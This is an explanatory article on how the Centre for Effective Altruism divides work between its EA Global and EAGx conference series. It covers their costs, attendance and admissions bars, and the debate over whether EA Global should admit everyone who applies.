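# EAGx and EA Global: how the two conference series divide their roles and choose their attendees

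## What are EA Global and EAGx, and who runs what?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them, mainly through their careers and donations. Its main causes include global health, animal welfare, pandemic prevention and AI safety, which is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports the movement by helping local groups, running an online forum and a newsletter, and organizing conferences. *Building sustainable momentum*, by CEA's chief executive and chief of staff (Zach and Oscar, 2026), reports that CEA had 66 core staff at the end of 2025 and spent $21.8 million on its operations that year.

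EA Global is CEA's own international conference series. It began in 2015 with three conferences in one month, in California, Oxford and Melbourne, and CEA now holds about three a year. Each lasts two or three days and includes talks and workshops, but attendees tend to get the most from one-to-one meetings, which they book with each other in an app. Harling (2025), who leads the series at CEA, estimated in *A reflection on EA Global London* that the 1,596 people at the June 2025 London conference probably held more than 10,000 meetings over the weekend.

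EAGx is the regional series. Local organisers run each conference with funding and support from CEA. The x in the name comes from TEDx, the community-run offshoot of the TED talks. The first two EAGx conferences, in Boston and Berkeley, took place on 30 April 2016.

EA Global normally covers all the movement's causes. In 2024 CEA focused the Bay Area conference on global catastrophic risks, which include risks from AI, but it dropped the theme for 2025. CEA explained in *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA events team* (2024) that it wanted to build the community around principles first, and that a large majority of the 2024 attendees would have come without the theme. AI still gets a lot of attention at the conferences. At London 2025, more than 400 people attended the closing session, where Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, and the researcher Fin Moorhouse discussed how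 effective altruism relates to AI safety. CEA has also set up a team for special AI events for people with experience in the movement, according to the *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) of its parent charity, Effective Ventures Foundation (UK).

### The division of labour

The division of roles described below draws on the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) page *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?* and on what CEA staff have written about budgets and venues.

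| Task | EA Global | EAGx |
|---|---|---|
| Money | CEA | CEA, on a budget the local team proposes |
| Venue | CEA | Local team |
| Programme | CEA | Local team |
| Admissions | CEA | Local team |
| Application website | CEA | CEA |
| Event app | CEA | CEA |
| Production | CEA | Local team |

CEA has more influence over EAGx than the table suggests because it controls the funding. Answering a question under the conference schedule that the Centre for Effective Altruism (2025) published in August, a CEA coordinator wrote that EAGx events in 2024 and 2025 cost roughly $70,000 to $280,000 each, including organisers' pay and travel support for attendees. CEA aims for a paid team of four to six people who work up to 1,500 hours in total over four to eight months, and it checks in with them regularly. It judges each budget separately. The coordinator wrote that having a student on the team who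 can book a cheap university building may change the projected cost by 30%, which can decide whether CEA thinks the event is worth funding.

Attendees' payments covered only about 16% of programme costs at EA Global in 2024 and about 9% at EAGx. The default EA Global ticket costs $500, with reduced and free tickets for those who need them, while most EAGx events have a free option and ask for a donation.

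Local EAGx teams find and book their own venues, but CEA presses them to negotiate. The organisers of EAGxNordics 2024 got 45% off their final venue contract, saving about $93,000. Local teams also run the event on the day, and they now pass a basic video-recording kit from one EAGx to the next to save on hiring audiovisual equipment. For EA Global, CEA hired a full-time production associate in 2024 to take over much of the work it had paid an outside company to do.

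People apply to either series through an account at effectivealtruism.org. CEA's staff read EA Global applications, and one approval covers every EA Global in that calendar year, whereas an EAGx application goes to the organisers of that one event. Attendees of both series get access to Swapcard, an event app where they write a profile, look through other people's and request meetings. CEA provides the app to the local EAGx teams.

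### A worked case: EAGxAustralasia 2025

*EAGxAustralasia 2025 Retrospective*, by Hutton and Loughhead, describes this arrangement from the local side. They led a team of six that spent about 1,580 hours, a little over CEA's ceiling, on a conference for 242 people. Hutton worked about 540 of those hours. Two years earlier, 23 organisers spent 2,440 hours on the Australian conference.

Since 2024 the event has had a permanent home in EA Australia, the national organisation, after passing between ad hoc committees. That lets the team reclaim sales tax on most expenses and keep equipment from year to year, such as a badge printer and three laptops for slides. The 2025 team replaced the traditional opening-night keynote, which had never drawn much of a public audience, with a fair for organisations. It made the whole menu nut-free after allergen problems at two of the previous three conferences.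 It also did its own marketing, including LinkedIn outreach that brought in seven people who would not otherwise have come, at about A$160 each.

The organisers had trouble with the tasks that CEA keeps. Applications closed early on the website, when the organisers had meant to extend them. The team noticed in the morning, New Zealand time, but the CEA staff who handle the website were in another time zone, and the problem wasn't fixed until late that evening. The organisers later heard second-hand of people who thought they had missed the deadline, and suspect that some never applied. A separate fault stopped attendees from registering in the last days before the conference, just as they were receiving messages telling them to register.

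Opening applications and launching Swapcard had already taken longer than planned. Hutton and Loughhead attribute the delays partly to CEA's capacity and timing (time zones, sickness and a staff retreat) and partly to their own unfinished branding and session details. They describe the website faults as short-lived, and the lost day was a small problem in a conference they were otherwise happy with. But a local team has to answer to its applicants for a system it can't repair, and it waits longer for help the further its working hours are from CEA's.

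### How large the two series are

By 30 April 2026, ten years after the first two events, 67 EAGx conferences had taken place, along with 18 EA Summits, a smaller and more introductory format that CEA added in 2024. These 85 events drew over 24,500 attendees in 20 countries. The largest, EAGxBoston 2022, had 935 attendees. CEA planned 10 EAGx events and at least 22 Summits for 2026.

EA Global has had fewer and larger conferences, with 24 between 2015 and August 2025. CEA's *10 Years of EA Global* (2025) puts attendance at over 18,000, but that figure starts in 2018 and includes online events, so it isn't directly comparable with the 24,500. Totals of this kind also count people again each time they attend. EA Global's three conferences in 2024 had 2,870 attendances by 2,294 different people.

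Counting each person only once gives a better comparison, and *CEA is growing again*, CEA's report on its growth in 2025, includes those counts for two years.

| Different people attending | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Global | 2,294 | 2,943 | 28% |
| EAGx | 2,866 | 3,238 | 13% |
| EA Summits | 409 | 1,095 | 168% |

CEA reports that EAGx grew by 20%, but its own attendance figures show growth of 13%. The 2025 EAGx figure also includes a student summit in London that CEA treated as "EAGx-like". By these figures, EA Global and EAGx reach audiences of nearly the same size in a year, and EA Global has been catching up.

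The 2026 EA Global dates were 13–15 February in San Francisco, 29–31 May in London and 16–18 October in New York. London had already drawn more applications before its deadline than it had the previous year, and David Solar expected it to be the biggest EA Global yet (*David Solar's quick takes*). For 2027, CEA has set San Francisco for 19–21 March and London for 28–30 May, and it is looking for a third date on the US East Coast. The 2026 EAGx conferences began in Mexico City in March. CEA's calendar, *Upcoming conferences*, listed six more between August and November, in Berkeley, Singapore, India, Oxford, Berlin and Australasia.

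### What a place costs

CEA says its events generally cost $500 to $2,000 per person, with EAGx towards the bottom of that range and EA Global towards the top. The range doesn't show how steeply costs have fallen. Nathan (2023), who managed the EA Global series at the time, reports in *How much do EAGs cost and why* that an EA Global cost roughly $1,500 to $2,500 per person in 2022 and 2023. That covered only direct costs; staff salaries, software and office space would have added about a quarter.

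EA Global's average cost per attendee, before ticket income, fell from about $2,000 in 2023 to about $1,600 in 2024. CEA served fewer meals, cut a stage from the Boston conference and reduced its spending on the London venue and catering from $1.7 million to $800,000. After subtracting ticket income, the cost per attendee fell from about $1,900 to about $1,300. For EAGx, it fell from $845 to $580, so an EAGx place in 2024 cost less than half as much as an EA Global place.

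Newer figures exist for single events. Harling gives about $850 per attendee, after ticket income, for EA Global London 2025. Herbert, in *EAGxAmsterdam 2025*, reports €387 per attendee for a conference of 517 people that December, down from €586 at the previous year's Dutch EAGx. The last three Australasian conferences cost between US$382 and US$452 per attendee, excluding travel support. The London figure does not represent EA Global in general, because London is a cheaper location. The 2024 Bay Area conference cost about $1,900 per attendee before ticket income.

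CEA's events staff attribute most of the cost difference between the two series to venues. Few buildings in big American and British cities can hold an EA Global, and those that can usually require organizers to use their caterers, set a minimum spend and mark up their services heavily. EAGx events need room for only 200 to 600 people, which is much easier to find, often at universities. Cheaper cities also help, but only to a limited extent, since EAGx events have also been held in expensive cities such as Sydney and Copenhagen.

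### How EA Summits changed the division

Until 2024 CEA had two formats, and EAGx was the more introductory of them. CEA had compared EAGx with smaller community events and concluded that low cost per head was a large part of what made EAGx good value. It started EA Summits partly to see how much lower that cost could go. *Announcing EA Summits, a new CEA-supported local event series* also describes a difference in purpose. EA Global and EAGx exist mainly to help people progress faster if they already have some "EA context", CEA's term for understanding of and engagement with the movement's core ideas. Those conferences do bring in new people, but CEA does not design them around that, whereas introducing newcomers is a main goal of Summits.

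A Summit often lasts one day, typically has no formal application and offers introductory talks. CEA puts less weight on one-to-one meetings there, because two people who know little about effective altruism are less likely to make a useful connection and may pass on misconceptions. It wants experienced people to attend as mentors. For a first trial, it suggested that they make up about a quarter of attendees, and that another quarter know little or nothing about effective altruism.

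Local organisers of Summits have more freedom than EAGx organisers. They get a small grant and little oversight, whereas an EAGx team works within a centrally managed budget. Summits in 2024 and 2025 cost $10,000 to $30,000 each and took 150 to 400 hours of work. CEA staff said in the comments on CEA's *EA conferences in 2024 and 2025* that Summits do not use CEA's application platforms. Their organisers therefore avoid the kind of fault that affected the Australasian team.

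Summits also let CEA test a location cheaply. In most cases, CEA now expects to support a summit in a new place before it pays for an EAGx there. The 2024 pilots in Brazil and Nigeria did well enough for CEA to start planning full EAGx conferences, and São Paulo held its EAGx in August 2025. The third pilot, in South Africa, drew less interest than CEA had hoped. Size does not reliably distinguish a summit from an EAGx. The Paris Summit of September 2025 had 240 people on site, according to EA France's *EA Summit 2025 Paris retrospective*, almost exactly as many as EAGxAustralasia that year.

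One event has moved the other way, from the community to CEA. In 2025 CEA staff took over the online EAGx conference, EAGxVirtual, and renamed it EA Connect, but kept much the same format (Sargent, 2025).

CEA's staff do not currently all describe the role of EAGx in the same way. CEA's call for applications to *EA Global 2026* recommends EAGx to people new to effective altruism and describes the series as being for newer people and those who support them. The 2026 note *EAGx and Summit events are coming up*, by a CEA coordinator for EAGx, describes that spring's conferences in Mexico City, Stockholm and Washington as events for people "already engaged with EA or doing related professional work", and recommends Summits to curious newcomers.

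Part of the difference comes from the point of comparison, since EAGx attendees are newer to effective altruism than those at EA Global and more involved than those at a Summit. But someone who had only just heard of effective altruism would still get different advice from the two descriptions. The coordinator's version fits better with how CEA measures its growth. CEA counts people who come to a Summit as exploring the movement, those at an EAGx as actively engaged, and those at EA Global as starting to act on its principles in a substantial way. That version also fits the attendance data. Depending on the event, between 24% and 64% of people at EA Global and EAGx conferences say it is their first, but CEA finds that far fewer know very little about effective altruism when they arrive.

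## How high is each admissions bar, and how many applicants clear it?

CEA aims EA Global at people who understand effective altruism well and already act on it in a significant way, and EAGx at people who know the basics and want to work out what to do next. EA Global approved 84% of applications in 2024, which surprised a number of people in the movement, including some who had assumed they had no chance.

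### How CEA judges an EA Global application

One member of CEA's admissions team reads each application, and one or two more read it if it is borderline. They may search online for the applicant or look at a LinkedIn profile, and they sometimes contact a reference. If an application has too little detail to judge, CEA asks for more information, always in general terms, so the applicant doesn't learn which answer fell short.

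Reviewers apply two main tests. The first is EA context, meaning whether the applicant can show that they understand the core ideas. CEA cares less about how long that took, though it gives credit for reading groups, fellowships and research programmes. Disagreement is fine if the applicant explains it. CEA's example of a good answer comes from someone who works on an unusual cause, knows that the movement doesn't treat it as a priority, and gives reasons for thinking this is a mistake. In its example of a weak answer, the applicant says only that their cause is "obviously in line with EA principles", which doesn't show whether they understand those principles.

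The second test is whether the applicant wants to make progress in a high-impact career, or help others do so, and is currently in a position to. The plan can be unsettled. CEA gives the example of a molecular biologist who is about to finish a PhD and leans towards alternative proteins, but is also looking into biosecurity. It contrasts this with an applicant who writes "I plan to start an AI safety organisation" but gives no details or sign of relevant experience. The goal is fine, but the reviewer can't tell how this person would reach it or how a weekend of meetings would help.

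Other answers are weak because they show too little EA context. For example, a student might plan to start a university group but show no knowledge of the ideas it would discuss, or an applicant might plan to improve the world by volunteering at a local animal shelter without explaining the choice. An applicant who mainly wants to meet like-minded people may understand effective altruism well, but CEA runs EA Global as a professional networking event and tries to filter out people who would come mostly to socialise.

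CEA relaxes the first test for some experienced professionals. It might admit a newcomer with more than 15 years in nonprofit governance and operations, or someone with good connections in philanthropy. These people could do a lot if they became more involved, and they often have skills other attendees lack.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has no quotas by cause, and asking for travel support or offering to volunteer does not affect the decision. A recommendation from a local group leader helps a little. According to CEA's FAQ, reviewers also consider past conduct, such as rudeness or heavy self-promotion at an earlier event, or in rare cases harassment or fraud. CEA invites some people directly, such as staff of relevant organisations.

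The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) acknowledges that much of this depends on judgement. In *How CEA approaches applications to our programs* (2022), it lists some of the things reviewers try to estimate, including how an applicant would add to the social environment, and accepts that reasonable people could disagree about the result. CEA rarely gives individual feedback. Rejected applicants can apply again after the conference's deadline has passed, and they face the same bar.

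### The EAGx test

EAGx applicants should be familiar with the core ideas of effective altruism, be interested in learning what to do with them, and come from or live in the region. The Centre for Effective Altruism counts people as familiar if they have finished an introductory programme or engaged with the ideas at a similar depth, and it encourages everyone at that level to apply. Anyone can take such a programme online for free. Applicants don't need to have taken significant action already.

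The local team for each conference applies this test, so the bar varies somewhat between events. A team may also have to reject people because its venue is full. Teams tend to prioritize applicants for whom theirs is the nearest EAGx that year, and may suggest that someone from Britain who applies to Boston try Oxford instead. They do make exceptions. In 2022, the Oxford and Prague conferences accepted some people from Israel, which had no EAGx of its own.

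Unlike EA Global, EAGx has a regional condition, so its bar is not simply a lower version of EA Global's. One Australian was accepted to EA Global San Francisco in 2019 while choosing a thesis topic, but EAGxSingapore rejected them in 2022, most likely because they had too little connection to Asia.

### Approval rates

CEA has published EA Global approval rates for five years, but not for 2020, when the series moved online because of the pandemic. Multiplying the number of applicants by the share who were not approved gives the approximate number of refusals.

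| Year | Conferences | Applicants | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Bay Area, London | 1,414 | 67.69% | about 460 |
| 2021 | London | 1,768 | 91.91% | about 140 |
| 2022 | Washington, San Francisco, London | 5,988 | 75.95% | about 1,440 |
| 2023 | Bay Area, London, Boston | 4,036 | 76.16% | about 960 |
| 2024 | Bay Area, London, Boston | 3,460 | 84.45% | about 540 |

The 2021 acceptance rate is unusually high because CEA also invited people to attend virtually. In the other years, the number of refusals changed much more than the acceptance rate did. CEA turned away about 900 fewer applicants in 2024 than in 2022, mainly because far fewer people applied.

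Between 2023 and 2024, applications fell by 576. Approvals fell by about 150 and refusals by about 420, so refusals account for nearly three quarters of the drop. These totals fit two explanations. CEA may have lowered the bar, and it suspects that its new leniency towards experienced professionals had some effect on the approval rate. Weaker applicants may also have stopped applying, perhaps because CEA was paying for less travel.

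Some people are admitted but still can't come, because CEA decides on travel support separately from admission. In 2024, 216 people cancelled their tickets because they couldn't afford to attend, about 30% of all cancellations. Another 360 people did not attend the Bay Area or London conference after CEA declined to pay for their travel, though some may have had other reasons.

### Undergraduates at the two series

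No overall approval rate for EAGx seems to be public, but there are figures for undergraduates. Jemima (2025), a group organiser who had badly misjudged EA Global's acceptance rate, asked the EA Global team for the real numbers and posted them on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Figures for EAGx followed in the same thread. Turned round to show refusals, they look like this:

| Undergraduates refused | EA Global | EAGx, 2024 and 2025 |
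|---|---|---|
| All | about 25% (2024) | about 18% |
| First-timers | about 50% (Bay Area 2025) | about 24% |

EAGx accepted a larger share of undergraduates than EA Global did. The gap was about 7 percentage points for undergraduates overall and about 26 for first-timers, those who had never been to either kind of conference, whom EA Global refused roughly twice as often as EAGx did. These numbers are rough because the EA Global figure for first-timers comes from a single conference, while the EAGx figure covers two years of events, and according to the thread nobody had checked the EAGx data closely. Still, a 26-point gap is too large to be explained by rounding.

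More introductory events accept an even larger share of applicants. The EA Student Summit's organisers wanted students who knew the basic ideas, and accepted around 95% of those who applied, according to *EA Student Summit question*. Most of the students they rejected had written too little for the organisers to tell whether they knew anything about effective altruism.

### Why an approval rate doesn't measure a bar

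An approval rate depends on who applies as well as on how strictly reviewers judge. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a conference and 800 clear the bar. The organisers announce the 80% rate, and the next year 500 more people apply who know little about effective altruism. If 100 of them clear the same bar, the rate falls to 60%, even though the standard hasn't changed and the conference has admitted more people. Jemima's thread includes the same warning about EAGx, that the rate may not stay high if enough people hear that it is.

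Some people also rule themselves out by not applying. In 2022 one forum user said they hadn't applied to EA Global for several years because they assumed that only people with EA jobs, formal fellowships or well-known names got in. They had led a discussion group at the 2018 conference. The people who do apply may be stronger or weaker on average as a result, depending on who else is put off. In late 2024 CEA suspected that many people who would clearly meet its bar were not applying.

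Refusals can also have little to do with the bar. Hutton and Loughhead report that the EAGxAustralasia team found several scam applications in 2025 from people trying to get travel money upfront. Refusing such applications lowers a team's approval rate.

The best comparison would have both series judge the same applications, but nobody appears to have done that. Comparing undergraduates with undergraduates at least removes differences in career stage, though it probably understates the gap between the two bars. Students who apply to EA Global are likely to be more involved than those who apply to their regional EAGx, yet EA Global rejects more of them. EAGx must also reject some applicants for living in the wrong region, regardless of how much they know.

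### How the EA Global bar has moved

In 2016 CEA held one large EA Global, with about 1,000 people, and accepted most applicants who were reasonably involved in the movement. Some attendees complained that it was so big they got lost in the crowd. CEA went back to holding several a year, and by 2019 each had 500 to 650 people, including speakers and staff.

Applicants had meanwhile become much more involved in effective altruism. In December 2019 West, Mayhew and Wise wrote in *More info on EA Global admissions* that the typical refused applicant had barely been involved in earlier years, but was now knowledgeable and had spent at least a few years in the movement. CEA might turn someone down because too many people from their local group had applied, because they worked in a crowded field such as machine learning, or because they had attended several times and a first-timer could use the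 place. Places were limited, so an application good enough for one conference might have failed at another with different competition.

West and colleagues considered the usual alternatives of higher prices, first come first served, and a lottery. They thought reading applications was a better way to give places to people who could use them, but acknowledged that it led to mistakes. EA Global had once rejected someone who, less than two years later, was working at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes.

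For a time CEA also tried giving priority to people who were not yet highly engaged but were well placed to become so. One software developer, who was already quite involved in effective altruism and looking for a job in the field, was rejected twice in a row, while the developer's partner, who was new to it and wanted to go for fun, got in both times. A CEA staff member guessed that the trial might have been the reason.

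By 2022, CEA described EA Global as an event for highly engaged people, with a high bar for admission. It also said that it no longer rationed places, but admitted everyone who met a single standard and booked venues large enough to hold them. However, its admissions FAQ still listed limited space as the most common reason for refusal, and its acceptance emails still asked people who couldn't come to give up their spot for someone else. CEA corrected both after forum users pointed them out, and the current FAQ lists poor fit for the event instead.

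CEA approved 76% of applicants under the 2022 bar, compared with 68% under the 2019 policy, and more than four times as many people, even though the 2022 bar sounded stricter. Removing the limit on places probably explains much of the increase. Reviewers may also have been more flexible than the description of the bar suggested. One forum user reported meeting a few students at the 2022 San Francisco conference who had only recently come across effective altruism and had not yet done anything significant because of it. These were only a few people at one event, but their attendance fits CEA's statement that it sometimes admits people with less experience.

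The bar has stayed roughly the same since 2023. The main change came in 2024, when CEA began giving less weight to EA context for applicants with significant work experience, because it wanted more mid- and later-career people.

No overall approval rate for 2025 or 2026 seems to be public. The call for applications to *EA Global 2026* refers people to an earlier overview from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which only has figures up to 2024. In February 2026, CEA reported that it had grown in 2025 without lowering the bar for its programmes. Amy Labenz, its director of events, had written in CEA's anniversary collection that the team kept to its standards rather than "opening the floodgates just to improve a metric". In May 2026, Solar, from the events team, told potential applicants that the bar was "more accessible than people often assume".

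These statements are compatible, because the bar can stay the same and still be lower than people think. Attendance figures can't confirm that it stayed the same, since better marketing and easier admission would both raise attendance. The only newer evidence on admissions is the Bay Area figure from early 2025, when CEA was still rejecting about half of the undergraduate applicants who had never attended before.

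## Should EA Global be open to everyone who wants to come?

In *Open EA Global* (2022), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that CEA should drop the admissions process and let anyone come. The previous EA Global had about 1,500 attendees, while the American Psychiatric Association's latest conference had 10,000 and NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, had 13,000. Because other organisers manage such numbers, Alexander concluded that CEA kept EA Global small by choice, which he thought was a mistake.

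Eli Nathan, who then led EA Global at CEA, replied that the conference exists to make the world better, rather than to serve people in the movement or make them happy. Alexander accepted that standard, but they disagreed about how much admitting everyone would reduce the good the conference does, and how much the movement loses by turning people away.

### What a bigger crowd would do to the conference

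Nathan thought the value of EA Global depended heavily on who was there, because attendees get the most from one-to-one meetings. He expected newcomers to get less out of these meetings, just as he would want to learn how machine learning works before going to a machine learning conference. He also worried that the people attendees most want to meet, who can offer jobs or mentoring, would be less keen to come if the event were open to everyone. These people sometimes told CEA this privately, but few would say it in public because it can sound elitist.

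A few people did say this in the comments under Alexander's post. Howie Lempel, then at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote that selective admissions made him more willing to meet strangers. He had skipped some years because the meetings exhausted him, and thought he would have skipped more if CEA hadn't selected people he could help. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said he would probably stop attending an open EA Global.

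Alexander asked what harm the extra people would do. A big concern for Nathan was that attendees would spend less of their time on the most valuable conversations, and he pointed out that many conversations happen by chance. Alexander replied that an expert on plant-based meat at EA Global is already among AI researchers, epidemiologists and development economists, and has to plan meetings carefully to find the right people. He doubted that chance conversations would become much less productive if the crowd doubled or tripled, even if many of the newcomers were still unsure about their careers. Nathan's concern is more reasonable for conversations at lunch and in the corridors than for meetings booked in the app, which people can turn down. The size of the harm therefore depends on how much of the conference's value comes from chance encounters, and nobody in the debate had a figure for that.

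Earlier conferences don't settle the question either. The crowded 2016 conference was the closest CEA has come to an open event, but it took place before CEA introduced the Swapcard app. One person who had been nervous about a larger EA Global found that the app kept useful connections as frequent as at smaller ones. Another commenter described a religious conference that admitted anyone, had up to 2,500 people and was possibly better than EA Global in some respects. It lasted five days, and any attendee could put on a session, so people met in workshops and discussion groups. To copy it, CEA would have to change EA Global's format as well as its admissions bar.

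CEA had also consulted its advisers, who included leaders of the movement's organisations, and they favoured selective events. When it polled attendees of the 2022 San Francisco conference, 34% wanted a larger event, 53% the same size and 14% a smaller one. Nathan acknowledged that the poll covered only people who had got in, and so left out those with the most obvious reason to want a larger event. It also left out people who stay away because EA Global is already too big for them, which biases the result the other way. People can also want a larger event without wanting an open one. One commenter thought EA Global should perhaps double or triple in size, but would lobby against opening it fully.

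### How many people refusal drives away

Alexander's first argument was that rejecting people hurts them and may lose the movement their help. He said a friend had volunteered at EA Global for several years, until the organisers said that they didn't need help and that the friend wasn't impressive enough to attend. When something went wrong and they begged the friend to come after all, the friend was obviously delighted to say no. Nathan said nobody on his team remembered the case, but that it could easily have happened a few years earlier.

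One sceptic doubted that open admission would make people much happier, because they would still fail to get jobs and grants and would notice informal tiers within the conference. Some of the hurt would probably remain, but this argument doesn't show how many people leave the movement because they were refused admission.

Alexander tried to put a number on that, with what he called a "totally made up" estimate. He assumed that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) refuses 1,000 people a year, that 5% of them leave the movement because they are angry or discouraged, and that another 5% leave for unrelated reasons but would have stayed after a good conference. The movement would then lose 100 people. CEA had not yet published its approval rates, but it released figures in 2024. The table uses them to replace the 1,000 with the real number of refusals, and shows the result for three loss rates.

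| Year | Lost at 10% | Lost at 5% | Lost at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 144 | 72 | 14 |
| 2023 | 96 | 48 | 10 |
| 2024 | 54 | 27 | 5 |

Alexander's guess of 1,000 refusals was too low for 2022, about right for 2023 and nearly twice the real figure for 2024. His assumed loss rate matters more, because the true rate could easily be several times lower. CEA had studied part of this question, and Nathan said an internal report had found that refusal had a real but relatively small effect in discouraging applicants from applying again or engaging with the movement.

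The second half seems harder to believe, because only people who would otherwise have left can count towards it. If a fifth of refused applicants would otherwise leave, a single conference would have to keep a quarter of that group to reach Alexander's 5%.

Some rejected applicants did leave effective altruism. One person whom CEA turned down for EA Global San Francisco in 2020 wrote that the refusal had played an important role in a long depression, and that they began to recover after distancing themselves from the movement, though they still donate. But people who are little affected by a refusal rarely write about it, so accounts like this can't show how often rejected applicants leave.

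### The physician whom CEA refused three times

The most detailed account came from a physician who joined the movement in 2010. As a student, she ran a campaign that got her university to buy only cage-free eggs, a change that cost the university $250,000 a year. She then chose medicine because the movement was recommending "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate. She had little contact with the movement during her training and returned through the online conference EAGxVirtual in autumn 2021.

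That winter CEA refused her application to EA Global London. She had written it quickly because she thought it was a formality. She applied to the Washington conference in April 2022 and heard nothing for four months. In July she described her disillusionment in a Facebook comment, which spread anonymously and became the first example in Alexander's post. Amy Labenz of CEA saw the comment and spoke to her for an hour. The conversation encouraged the physician, who joined events in New York and, after a second refusal, spent two hours on a third application. It described her growing medical practice, her plans to fund work on animal suffering and her offer of free medical advice to attendees. CEA refused it a week later and declined to give feedback.

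Labenz replied that she had explained the initial refusal during the call and had said that EAGx would be a better fit. She didn't think the physician's account reflected this. The physician agreed that Labenz had given a distinct reason, but didn't trust that it was the only one, or a good one. Labenz also wrote that when people were upset about a refusal, there were often clear reasons in their background or behaviour that CEA couldn't share. Neither she nor the physician made the reason for this refusal public, so outsiders can't tell whether CEA made a mistake.

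The physician objected to CEA measuring discouragement by whether people apply again, because the form fills in old answers and reapplying takes little effort. Someone can apply three times and feel worse each time. Nathan had said that everyone above "a specific bar" gets in, and she found this hard to reconcile with Labenz's advice not to take the decision personally.

She proposed that CEA sort refusals by reason and send applicants a prepared email for each, with suggestions such as joining a local group. She also wanted it to survey the people it refused, publish its refusal rates and its internal report, let outsiders audit a random sample of decisions, and give the conference a less inclusive name. CEA's general position that year was that detailed feedback on thousands of applications would be a poor use of staff time, and that it often had nothing constructive to suggest. It also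 feared that applicants would use feedback to game the system. One commenter found this last argument weak, since CEA could still reject anyone who followed the letter of its advice but not the spirit.

CEA did publish its approval rates two years later. A short survey of refused applicants would also have been cheap, and would have given better evidence than either side had about how many of them left the movement. The physician herself stayed. By May 2023 she was organising meetups for people in the movement who work on animal welfare, and planned to attend EAGxNYC that summer.

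### Whether CEA can recognise promise

Alexander also doubted that anyone can reliably pick out promising people. In early 2020, he and the journalist Kelsey Piper gave career advice to a student group full of overachievers. In his own early 20s, Alexander was teaching English in Japan for $20,000 a year, and at a similar age Piper was on leave from college and babysitting in exchange for room and board. He thought that at that age the two of them would have looked like the least promising members of the group.

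People who had known Piper in Stanford's effective altruism group, which she had led, disputed the example, saying she had obviously been promising even then. Piper said that anyone could judge her ability from her blog, though she was a bit of a mess by conventional measures. Another commenter pointed out that every selection process makes mistakes, but people still use them to give out jobs and grants. The comparison with jobs is limited, because a job goes to one person, whereas CEA said it had room at EA Global for everyone who met the bar.

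Alexander also worried that selection rewards conformity. He cited Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops working well once people aim for it. If CEA admits people who fit its current idea of promise, it may miss those with ideas the movement lacks. At a dinner during EA Global 2017, he sat across from a recovering alcoholic who wanted to reduce the social pressure to drink and could cite studies on the harm it did. Alexander still thought about that conversation more than any other from the weekend. Labenz replied that reviewers also look for good reasoning, and that some people who know little about the movement's principles get in because they make a clear case for their plans.

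Other examples fit Alexander's argument better. A startup founder whom CEA rejected for London complained that admissions gave too much weight to activities like running a local effective altruism group and too little to achievements elsewhere. Nathan noted that CEA had accepted the founder for two later conferences after he updated his application. Another person got in on a second attempt after getting an internship at an effective altruism organisation, and remarked that they were still the same person. CEA's 2024 decision to expect less EA context from experienced professionals partly addresses the founder's complaint, but it does less for a newcomer with an unusual idea and no impressive career.

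### Places that nobody was taking

Some people don't apply because they think someone else deserves the place more. Alexander didn't apply because he tends to arrive late and leave early, and couldn't justify taking a place from a student who had dreamed of going for years. When he mentioned this in a group of five, two others said they had stopped applying for similar reasons. He guessed there could be hundreds of such people.

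Nathan replied that Alexander wouldn't be displacing anyone, because CEA no longer rationed places. Commenters pointed out that the acceptance email and admissions page implied the opposite. So did an email about the Washington conference, sent five days earlier, which asked people to "release" their tickets if they couldn't come. Nathan changed that wording too. Another applicant asked why CEA had put them on a waiting list for London if places weren't limited. Nathan hadn't been on the team at the time, but said CEA barely used the waiting list for San Francisco and didn't expect to use one again soon.

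He also said that the size of the conference didn't really affect the bar for admission, though perhaps it should. San Francisco had come close to its venue's limit without CEA turning anyone away for lack of space, and the next Bay Area venue could hold at least 2,500. Someone who had served on hiring committees remained sceptical. In their experience, committees accept clearly strong candidates and reject clearly weak ones, but worries about space influence the decisions in between. That could happen unintentionally at EA Global too, though a venue with ample space makes it less likely.

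In 2024, CEA was still hearing that some people in its target audience didn't apply because they feared their attendance wouldn't be worth the cost. It told them to leave that judgement to CEA, which would only admit people whose attendance it was willing to pay for.

### What could be selective instead

Alexander wanted to open EA Global to everyone but keep some selection elsewhere. CEA could give the networking app only to the 1,500 most promising people, or it could run selective conferences on particular causes. He also suggested charging ordinary attendees a little more to pay for other people's travel.

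Nathan thought an exclusive app would make more people feel like second-class citizens and would not help with unplanned conversations. He liked the idea of specialist conferences, but CEA had no capacity to run them. CEA has since set up a team for selective AI events, so part of Alexander's plan now exists, though EA Global is still selective.

Others suggested adding an open event and leaving EA Global as it was. Some wanted a big expo, like an anime convention, where fans can bring their friends. An organiser of EAGxBerlin asked whether anyone would really give up five conferences of 1,000 people for one of 10,000, and warned that a failure on that scale would upset a lot of people at once. People also wanted more talks. One speaker complained that EA Global now had so few that he was giving more or less the same lecture at EAGx conferences around the world.

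### Whether EAGx answers the complaint

CEA's main answer to people who want a more open conference is EAGx. One reader of Alexander's post, a marketing professional about a year into the movement, had already applied to EAGxBerlin, which turned him down and told him to apply to a conference near home. He applied to EA Global in Washington, and CEA told him to apply to an EAGx. Both answers were reasonable, but his region had no EAGx coming up until, probably, Boston the following spring, so for months he could attend only the online conference.

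Another commenter asked why EAGx should have regional limits if it was the only series with a low bar. The head of the series at CEA replied that local coordination had benefits, that flying everyone to one place was expensive, and that one or two conferences a year was probably enough for most people. He hoped to hold a conference in each region every year, with a lot of overlap between regions. A critic objected that people choose nearby events anyway, so organisers don't need to make them, and that strict limits would weaken the links between the movement's centre and its outlying groups. The head of the series conceded that his point about flying everyone to one place had been "a bit of a strawman", but said many people did apply to conferences very far away.

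A third commenter defended the limits for events in countries such as India or Kenya, arguing that if too many people came from the movement's big hubs, the event would become another, more distant EA Global and the local community would get less out of it. That seems a good reason to reserve most spots for local people, but a weaker reason to refuse someone who has no local EAGx, and several conferences were already making exceptions for people in that position.

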